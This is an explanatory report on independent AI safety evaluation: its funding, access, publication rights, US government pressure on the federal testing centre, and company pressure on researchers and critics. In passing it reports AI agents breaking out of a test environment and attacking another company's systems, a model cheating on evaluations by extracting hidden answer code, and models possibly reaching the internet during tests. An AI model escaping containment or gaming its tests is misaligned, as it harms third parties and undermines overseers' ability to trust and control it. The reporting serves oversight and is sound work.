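# Keeping independent AI safety research alive under political and funding pressure

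## What independent AI safety research is and what it depends on

Independent AI safety research is the testing, study or criticism of AI systems by people when the developer does not control their pay, access or right to publish. The developers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and most of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. An evaluator is a person or organisation that tests a system's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. An audit is broader than an evaluation, because an outsider assesses whether a developer's safety claims and practices hold up against stated criteria. The field also includes critics without access to unreleased models, who read what the companies publish and point out where it falls short.

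The field is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred full-time employees worldwide are dedicated to outside safety evaluation, most of them in a handful of non-profits and government institutes.

### What outsiders add

AI companies employ their own safety teams, which know the models better than any outsider can. Brundage and colleagues argue against relying on these teams alone, because a close-knit team tends to dismiss its own doubts and may lack the expertise to foresee how a system will cause harm outside the company. The company also gains from an early release, so safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off before they are ready. Many of Brundage's colleagues on the paper work for organisations that carry out outside assessments, which gives them a stake in the conclusion. But the paper also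 cites cases in which British and American government testers found safety problems before a release and the developers then fixed them.

A good example is METR's 2026 review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. In the section it reviewed, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic based this partly on a survey about how the model was performing in use inside the company. METR, which drew on some non-public material, found that the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poor framing, and so gave little evidence about the risk either way. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left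 out the danger that could arise if AI greatly speeds up research well before it can do all of it.

METR concluded that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. The review showed that Anthropic had reached a probably correct conclusion by an argument that could not support it. This matters because Anthropic would presumably use the same kind of argument for its next, more capable model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

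Outsiders can also look at several companies at once, which no internal team can do. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working toward an answer.

After an accident, an outside account lets readers compare the company's version with another. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's post-mortem ran to 37 pages, and METR and Redwood Research, an independent research group, published 91 pages on the same day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*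 (2026) drew on the work of three investigators, who were able to work on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days because OpenAI let them in.

### Who does the work

Non-profit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which concentrates on deception by AI models, do much of the most detailed testing. Donors pay for most of their work, and companies sometimes pay fees as well. A donor can cut them off by ending a grant, or a developer by ending access to its models.

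University groups depend on their universities' budgets, public research grants and private gifts. A grant agency, a university administration or an AI company that hires away their staff can stop their work.

Government institutes are publicly funded, and the ministers who oversee them can shrink, redirect or close them. The largest is Britain's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. Its American counterpart, founded as the AI Safety Institute and known at the start of 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far fewer resources.

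Commercial auditors and security firms take fees from the companies they examine, and a client that dislikes the findings can hire someone else next time. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients. Commercial auditing of AI is growing, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the consultancy Accenture among the company's evaluators, alongside the non-profit SecureBio.

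Campaigning critics and rating projects, such as AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index, work mostly from public documents, so a developer has little access to take away from them and is left with legal threats and public rebuttal. They rely on donors or subscribers, who can withdraw their support.

### Six things the work needs

All these bodies need people, money, access to models, compute (the computing power to run tests), legal protection and freedom to publish. Different actors control each of these, and some can act much faster than others.

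| Need | Who can withdraw it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| People | AI companies, by hiring them; governments, by refusing visas | Within a notice period, or at once for a visa |
| Money | Donors, government departments, paying clients | Usually at the next renewal; sooner if the terms allow termination |
| Access to models | The developer | The same day |
| Compute | The developer that gives free use; otherwise whoever pays the bill | The same day, or when the budget runs out |
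| Legal protection | The developer, by suspending accounts or suing; legislators and courts, by changing the rules | Minutes for an account; months or years for a lawsuit or a law |
| Freedom to publish | Whoever holds a contractual right to approve or redact | On the eve of publication |

METR's head, posting as elizabethbarnes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, wrote that the central constraint on its work is hiring excellent researchers and engineers, and that fundraising limits hiring because METR competes directly with AI companies whose pay has soared. Universities are also losing people. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, describe friends and colleagues leaving posts at Stanford, the University of Texas and elsewhere. People who accept good job offers don't mean to weaken outside scrutiny, but their leaving has that effect, and a dozen departures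 matter in a field of a few hundred people.

In most places, the law lets developers decide what access evaluators get. Brundage and colleagues found at the start of 2026 that most evaluators could only send a model inputs and read its outputs, as any customer can, and that testing windows rarely exceeded a few weeks. Some evaluators have since gained much deeper access. In October 2026, Anthropic began to give a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Testing can also stop quickly when one party controls access. When Anthropic found signs that models might have reached the internet during security tests, it halted all its cyber evaluations that same day, according to IT Brief New Zealand, though it had good reason to. Open-weight models are the exception, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with enough compute can keep testing them without permission.

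Independent researchers often get compute from the same companies that give them access to models. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text by which companies measure and charge for the use of their models). If a developer stopped providing free tokens, METR would have to pay to use that developer's models, even if it still had access to them.

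Researchers most clearly need legal protection when they test a company's defences against misuse. To learn whether a company would notice a criminal who spreads a harmful task over several accounts, a researcher has to look like an ordinary customer and break the terms of use, because special permission would spoil the test. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend safe harbours, which are promises or laws that shield good-faith researchers from lawsuits or account suspension if they follow established good practice.

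Even a single evaluator's freedom to publish varies from contract to contract. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR still reported in the summary that it had detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run on the same test software. For instance, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Anthropic had a right of veto over another review that autumn, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but made no redactions.

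The team now inside Anthropic has better terms. It can publish its conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but Anthropic may still require it to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The scope of this right became clear in November. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because it said the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and to state whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists and roughly what kind it is, but have to trust METR's reading of it.

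### Independence as a matter of degree

Hardly any evaluator of unreleased models is fully independent by the definition at the start. METR is probably the best-documented case. It does well on funding, since its donors include foundations, individuals and pooled funds, and it refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. It does less well on access, which the companies grant, and its right to publish depends on the engagement. It also gets some money from governments, including funding from the UK's AI Security Institute and payments from the European AI Office for technical assistance.

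Anthropic's own test of independence is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR fails any serious version of that test. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. He argues that a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to step aside. He adds that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges has a point about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove those supervisors.

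The effect of social ties is harder to judge. METR's review of the February report bluntly criticized Anthropic's reasoning, which suggests that closeness has not silenced METR. But METR agreed with the company's conclusion in that case, so the review did Anthropic little harm. Readers of published criticism also can't see what an evaluator chose to leave out. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work at METR, acknowledge that evaluators who hope for access to the next model may feel an implicit pressure to soften what they write.

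Research groups that are independent of companies can still depend heavily on someone else. A government institute needs no company's money, but a single minister may decide its future. A non-profit may rely on one foundation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists a grant of $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, after one of $8.5 million in April 2025. A donor of that size could do great damage just by changing its priorities, even though it has no model to sell and may never interfere.

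### People, organisations and the function

"Keeping independent research alive" can mean keeping researchers safe and employed, keeping an organisation running, or maintaining outside scrutiny, whoever performs it. Any one of these can happen without the others. If METR lost its donors, its engineers would probably have offers from AI companies within weeks, but the outside scrutiny they provided would be gone. An organisation can also keep its offices and staff but abandon its purpose by moving to subjects that offend nobody. Outside scrutiny can continue after an organisation closes if another body has the skills, access and courage to take over, but there are so few evaluators that no such body may exist for a given kind of test.

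The available evidence divides along the same lines. Documented cases of pressure from governments and companies mostly concern organisations and named individuals. They show that pressure occurred but not how often, because an evaluator who quietly loses access may never mention it. Funding records and measurements of access make some counting possible for the bodies that disclose them. The longest record by far is about people, and includes the archives of scholar rescue from 1933 to 1945, later studies of how expulsion and emigration affected research, and the files of present-day networks for academics in danger. Institutions that moved abroad or found a host there show what an organisation can take with it. The material on the function consists mainly of proposals, including arm's-length funding, in which the money passes through a body that the payer does not control. Brundage and colleagues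 found little empirical evidence on how well such payment models work.

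## Documented cases of political pressure on AI evaluators and critics

Governments can pressure AI evaluators and critics by cutting their budgets, replacing their directors, stopping their publications or refusing them visas. The best-documented case concerns the US government's own AI testing centre. The centre is outside the AI companies' control, but it has always answered to the Commerce Secretary, and so to the president.

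### The American testing centre, 2023 to 2025

The Commerce Department created the centre as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Joe Biden's direction. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Its staff wrote guidelines for safe AI and tested new models, with the companies' voluntary cooperation. According to Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta signed up to help, but Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla did not. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

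Donald Trump took office in January 2025 and quickly rescinded Biden's executive order on AI safety. In early February, the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced that she was leaving. Two weeks later, news outlets reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, starting with those on probation. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because it was so new, and Meyer wrote that the cuts might end the institute.

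The actual cuts were much smaller. In March, Axios (2025) reported that NIST had dismissed 73 probationary employees. Of these, 42 worked in the offices that run the subsidy programme for American chip factories, and none of the 73 were technical staff. The closure suggested by the February headlines never happened. The threat may still have done some damage, because technical staff who expect to lose their jobs can easily find work in industry.

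In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and continued to test models. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries. He also told it to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation, so the centre now had to promote the industry whose products it tested.

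### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the centre, then dropped him within days. Accounts differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A department official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the Washington Post reported that officials had asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* says he held the job for four days.

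Anthropic was then in open conflict with the administration. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". The department did not argue that someone who has just left an AI company should not lead the testing of that company's models, though that would be a respectable argument. It presumably knew where Burns had worked when it chose him. If the Post's account is right, Burns probably lost the job because his former employer was out of favour with the administration.

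Fall resigned after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head of the centre while keeping his other job.

### Executive Order 14409 and the publication halt

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order may not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

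The testing centre does not appear in the order. The Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, is only one of several officials the three lead agencies must consult.

A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the Journal's report, identified Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. The centre would continue testing models and working with other agencies. The order itself does not require a pause in publication.

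The reported reason was national security. Officials worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The centre's own tests support the worry about hacking. It tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated company network. NIST (2026) concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed-weight models had completed it in six or seven out of ten.

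But NIST published those results on 23 July, about six weeks after the reported halt. It had released an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on 17 July (NIST, 2026), and the centre's news list includes an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August. The centre has also issued general guidance, including a draft on how to measure the extra help that AI gives people with a task, which is open for comment until February 2027. Some press reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research are therefore too sweeping. It does seem to have stopped reporting publicly on American models, since all the models assessed in these later publications are Chinese.

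There is a security argument for treating the two groups differently. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so a public warning mostly helps defenders, while a report on an unreleased American model could expose weaknesses that its developer has not yet fixed. But the centre could deal with that by delaying the report or leaving out the dangerous details. Publishing only on Chinese models also gives readers a skewed picture, even if every report is accurate, because they learn where Chinese safeguards fail but have to rely on the companies and on private evaluators such as METR to learn where American ones do.

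Members of both parties objected. On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's new role but asked that the centre keep its own, with its research published "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and noted that the centre had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Budd's office published the letter four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). In August the Democratic representative Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Department to complain that results were no longer coming out, although Khanna (2026) cited the July assessment of Kimi K3 in the same letter. Both men relied heavily on competition with China, which is probably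 a more persuasive argument in Washington than the independence of evaluators.

The government has also withheld its new voluntary testing framework, which it finalised in August, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Cairncross's office then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without them, outsiders can't judge whether the classified process adequately replaces the reports they used to get.

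### Closer to the White House

In September 2026 Trump ordered all departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The official duties on NIST's page of the same name are nearly word for word those Lutnick issued in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". They still include leading unclassified evaluations of models that may threaten national security. The page does not mention the classified process that the NSA now runs alongside these evaluations.

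In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a press report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the job. In November, the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It relied on two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect people still working there. The centre still had no permanent director, and its annual budget was $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

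A White House official attributed the October plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which is plausible. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) had described influence over AI policy as spread among Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Cairncross and several others. It also reported that Bessent and Cairncross were clashing over the response to new models. Some officials thought that the June order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. The halt may therefore have had as much to do with rivalry over who controls AI testing as with any wish to hide results.

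Supporters of the move argue that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It would benefit from both, because a small unit inside a standards agency is easy to ignore and can't match the salaries that AI companies offer. But by November the move had brought no reported budget increase.

Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. The Brennan Center, in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), argued that cuts to agencies, contradictory aims and openness to outside interests had undermined trust in the administration's oversight of AI. However, OpenAI publicly asked for the centre to be strengthened just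 before the halt, which is evidence against the idea that the government silenced the centre for the industry's benefit.

The critics have a stronger case about the chain of command. Cairncross reportedly helped order the halt, and under the October plan the centre's senior officials would report to him and one other person, which would make it hard for them to press for publication. The reporting so far shows that reports on American models are missing, but not that anyone has changed a result. Missing reports and altered results need different remedies. A law could require publication by a certain date, but only people with access to the original data could detect a doctored finding. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law making the centre a permanent unit of NIST. That would make it harder to abolish but would not by itself protect its right to publish.

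### Research grants

The US government also influences research it pays others to do. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic computer science, announced that it had terminated grants that did not fit its priorities, including those on diversity, equity and inclusion and those on misinformation. Over the following weeks it ended well over a thousand grants.

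Many of them were on a list of about 3,400 grants that Senator Ted Cruz's staff drew up in 2024 by searching for words they associated with left-wing causes. Such searches catch a lot of unrelated work. ProPublica found that the list included a project to develop a device to treat severe bleeding, apparently because the description contained the words "victims" and "trauma".

Researchers at the University of California sued, and in June 2025 the federal judge Rita Lin ordered several agencies to restore their grants. She found that the government had probably discriminated against particular viewpoints and had ended grants by form letter, without giving proper reasons. In August 2025 the Supreme Court made such cases harder to win when it decided by five votes to four, in a case about health research grants, that claims over terminated grants probably belong in a separate court that hears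 contract disputes with the government. In 2026 another court ruled against terminating grants based on keywords. The lawsuits helped some researchers get their money back, but a laboratory that has let its staff go can't easily restart a project a year later.

In August 2025, Trump ordered agencies to have senior political appointees review new grants. He also told his budget office to rewrite the general grant rules so that agencies could end grants for convenience, without having to show that the researcher had done anything wrong. A proposed rule would put more of this political control into regulation, which a later president could not undo as quickly as an order.

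The terminations seem to have done fairly little harm to AI safety research. The National Science Foundation did not name it as a target, and the non-profit evaluators rely mostly on private donors. Academics who study bias in AI systems or the spread of AI-generated falsehoods were the most exposed, because their work falls within or close to the two subjects the foundation named. The proposed rule is a bigger danger for AI safety. An appointee who dislikes a project on AI risk would not need a keyword to reject it, and the applicant might never find out why. Some researchers have started to look for new donors.

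### Campaigns that call evaluators partisan

Campaigners can attack the reputation of private evaluators, even though no minister can reorganise them. In September 2026 the Foundation for Freedom Online, an American group that campaigns against what it regards as online censorship, published an article about them, *The Emerging AI Safety Blob*. The article compares AI safety with the "censorship industry", the group's name for the researchers and officials who worked against disinformation on social media. It describes a cycle in which companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming incidents, donors subsidise journalists who cover them, and public fear brings the evaluators more power. The group expects the people who define "safe" AI to gain influence over what AI systems tell the public.

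One of the foundation's main examples is Aviv Ovadya, a researcher who in 2021 suggested alternatives to banning Trump from Facebook, including holding back his posts for seven days and having experts review them. In 2023 OpenAI appointed Ovadya to a committee advising on ten grants of $100,000 each, for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. The foundation links to documents that support both facts. They show that someone who had worked on rules for social media went on to work on rules for AI, but neither fact has much to do with testing whether a model can hack a network or deceive its users.

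The foundation's summary criticises METR because its chief executive has argued for open borders and because it collaborates with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets more than half its funding from the federal government. Neither point is evidence about whether METR's measurements are right. METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey and its finding that an OpenAI model cheated on tests have no obvious connection with immigration, and an expert could dispute either without knowing the political views of METR's staff.

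The foundation's argument about conflicts of interest is stronger. It points out that people who invest in AI companies also support organisations that assess them, and that evaluators stand to gain if the law requires evaluations. People who want much stricter oversight of AI companies have raised similar objections. These concerns are reasonable for any evaluator, and METR addresses some of them by disclosing its donors and its staff's social ties. But critics can use such disclosures in further hostile articles, which gives evaluators some reason to disclose less.

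An article like this does little harm by itself. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, ran into far more trouble when politicians and litigants took up similar accusations. During the 2020 US election, the observatory helped lead a project that tracked false claims about voting and reported some to social media companies. The Foundation for Freedom Online and its founder, the former State Department official Mike Benz, were among those who called this censorship on the government's behalf. In 2023 a House committee chaired by Jim Jordan subpoenaed Stanford's records, and a conservative legal group backed a lawsuit against the researchers.

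By June 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory's founding director, Alex Stamos, had stepped down, Stanford had not renewed the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta, and the observatory had given up its election work. The newsletter Platformer reported that the university had spent millions of dollars on legal costs. Stanford denied that it was closing the observatory because of outside pressure, and said that work on child safety would continue and that the founding grants were about to run out. Outside pressure and expiring grants may both have contributed, since donors and universities are less eager to renew a project that attracts subpoenas.

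Later that month the Supreme Court dismissed a related case, in which two states accused the federal government of pressing platforms to remove posts, because the plaintiffs had not shown an injury that would let them sue. The decision came too late to help the observatory's election team. Some of the work continued at the University of Washington, a partner in the 2020 project, which studied election rumours in 2024. Few AI evaluators have a partner that could continue their work in this way.

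### Entry bans and a British change of course

In December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country. They were Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who helped shape the European Union's law on online platforms, and four leaders of non-profits: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German group HateAid. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of organising efforts to make American platforms censor American views. The five and their defenders rejected this as an attack on legitimate regulation and research.

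The bans were mainly about social media, but they also affected an organisation that tests AI. In August 2025, Ahmed's group had published a study in which researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about subjects such as self-harm, dieting and drugs. They judged about half of ChatGPT's 1,200 answers harmful. Ahmed is a permanent resident of the United States, so he faced possible detention and deportation. He sued, and within days a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

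Visa decisions are a powerful form of pressure because they are quick and hard to challenge from abroad. They can also affect people the government never names. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, and most of the companies whose models they study are American. A researcher on a temporary visa might reasonably avoid a subject that got someone else barred, even if the government had no interest in AI safety research.

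Britain offers a milder case. In February 2025 its government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would no longer work on bias or AI-generated disinformation. According to Meyer, this came days after a summit in Paris at which Vice President JD Vance had called for less regulation of AI. The timing suggests but does not prove that British ministers wanted to stay on good terms with Washington, and an elected government is entitled to set priorities for an institute it pays for. The institute kept a large budget, continued to publish, and worked with the American centre on the public assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Even so, a well-funded institute had stopped research on bias and disinformation while continuing its work on hacking and weapons.

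### Mechanisms, frequency and silence

Case reports are useful for showing how pressure works. At Stanford, a congressional committee took up campaigners' accusations, which left the university with legal bills. At the American testing centre, the dates show that assessments of Chinese models continued after officials reportedly stopped the public reports. The causes are often less certain than the events. Stanford's grants were running out anyway, and the Commerce Department never explained why it dropped Burns.

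Nobody can calculate what share of AI evaluators and critics have faced such pressure, because there is no complete list of them. The known cases come mostly from Washington and from famous institutions, where journalists have many sources. A university group in a smaller country could lose its grant for political reasons without any press coverage.

Self-censorship is even harder to see. A researcher may take the word "bias" out of a grant application, or an evaluator may delay a critical report until after a congressional hearing, and neither has any reason to announce it. Anonymous surveys could uncover some of this, and so could comparing grant applications from before and after April 2025. A count of public disputes would miss it, and could even fall as pressure grew, because people who avoid a subject give no one a reason to punish them.

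## Documented cases of company pressure, and legal protection for researchers

A company can hinder outside research without going to court or enlisting the government. It writes the rules for using its models, decides who gets early access to new ones, and can offer its critics jobs. If it does go to court, it usually has far more money than its opponents. Some of the clearest precedents involve social media companies, because researchers have been in conflict with them for longer than with AI developers.

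### Terms of service and suspended accounts

Anyone who uses a commercial AI model must accept the developer's terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much ordinary safety research, such as looking for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The companies wrote these rules to deter criminals, but the rules also let them close a researcher's account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal.

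Longpre's group said that, to its knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The group withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check them. It does describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and a co-author of the paper. He and the scientist Gary Marcus had shown that Midjourney's image generator would produce close copies of copyrighted film images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and the company blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts. In its terms, Midjourney also warned anyone whose deliberate copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

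Southen was studying copyright, but a company can suspend a safety researcher in the same way. Longpre and colleagues described the wider effects, based on conversations among themselves and with other researchers. Some people chose milder tests than they thought the risks deserved, or shared sensitive findings only with friends. Many worked on Meta's Llama 2 because they could download it and nobody could suspend them. This evidence is informal, and the group acknowledges that it leaves out people who were too worried to start such research.

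Facebook's treatment of a team at New York University is the best-known precedent. The team's Ad Observatory studied political advertising through volunteers, who installed a browser extension that copied the advertisements they saw and information about how advertisers had targeted them. In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook demanded that the researchers stop. In August 2021 it disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others connected with the project. The researchers also lost access to Facebook's advertising archive and to CrowdTangle, a tool they were using to study vaccine misinformation.

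Facebook argued that the extension collected data about people who had not agreed to it, and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It had reason to be careful, having agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion over privacy failures after an academic's app passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The New York researchers replied that they collected information about advertisers, not about private users. Two days after the shutdown, a senior FTC official, Samuel Levine, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. The letter weakened Facebook's legal justification but did not require it to restore the accounts.

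### X's lawsuits

A lawsuit is slower and more expensive for the company than a suspension, but it can threaten an organisation's existence. In July 2023 Elon Musk's X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), whose researchers later posed as teenagers to test ChatGPT. According to Courthouse News' *Judge dumps X data scraping suit against hate speech monitor*, X accused the group of breaking its terms of service by using software to collect posts, and then publishing reports on harmful content to scare off advertisers.

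X sued mainly for breach of contract and asked for the advertising revenue it had lost. It did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. If the suit had succeeded, a company could have used its terms of service to make critics pay for accurate reports. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others urged the court not to allow this, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*.

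Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's lawsuit against the non-profit CCDH in March 2024. Kolodny's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out* reports that he wrote that the case "is about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed, and the judges who heard the appeal in 2026 seemed sceptical of its claims, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned the damages X claimed under the contract, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information.

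EFF regards the dismissal as a precedent that protects critics of powerful companies. It probably discourages similar suits in California, but one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. The ruling also does not give researchers any right to collect data or keep their accounts.

X has also sued Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, in the United States, Ireland and Singapore, after the group reported in 2023 that advertisements on the platform were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts. Media Matters persuaded an American judge to block the foreign cases, but in December 2025 an appeals court lifted the block because the group had waited too long to ask for it, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). Media Matters said it had already spent millions of dollars on the litigation. An AI evaluator that publishes online could also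 be sued in several countries, since its reports are available in many places where the developer has customers.

No AI developer's suit against a safety evaluator has attracted comparable attention. But according to Longpre and colleagues, when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss claims, arguing that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

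### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

The best-documented legal pressure from an AI developer on its critics arose from a lawsuit in which those critics were not parties. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had sued to stop it from becoming a for-profit company. In April 2025, OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing him of a "relentless" campaign against it, including press attacks, harassing legal claims and a sham bid for its assets (OpenAI, 2025). It then sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to organisations that had criticised its restructuring. At least seven non-profits received them, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

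One of the nonprofits OpenAI subpoenaed was the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' practices and had a single employee, its founder Tyler Johnston. It had helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on the company's history. Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* that a process server came to Johnston's home in August while he was away. OpenAI wanted to know who had funded the Midas Project, when and how much, and asked for all its documents about OpenAI's governance and structure, including confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Johnston said he would not have minded a question about Musk. He also said the group's public tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 in the previous year.

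Encode, a policy group with three staff, had worked on SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety. OpenAI asked Encode for all documents and communications about the law or its possible effect on OpenAI. Another group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, reportedly received similar requests about two other California bills.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, publicly defended the subpoenas. He said that Encode had filed a brief in the Musk case opposing the restructuring, and that the other groups had also seemed to oppose it and might have had Musk's backing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he added that OpenAI was not suing Encode and that having a sheriff's deputy deliver the papers was normal procedure. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, and said it had only sent comments on how to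 align the law with other standards.

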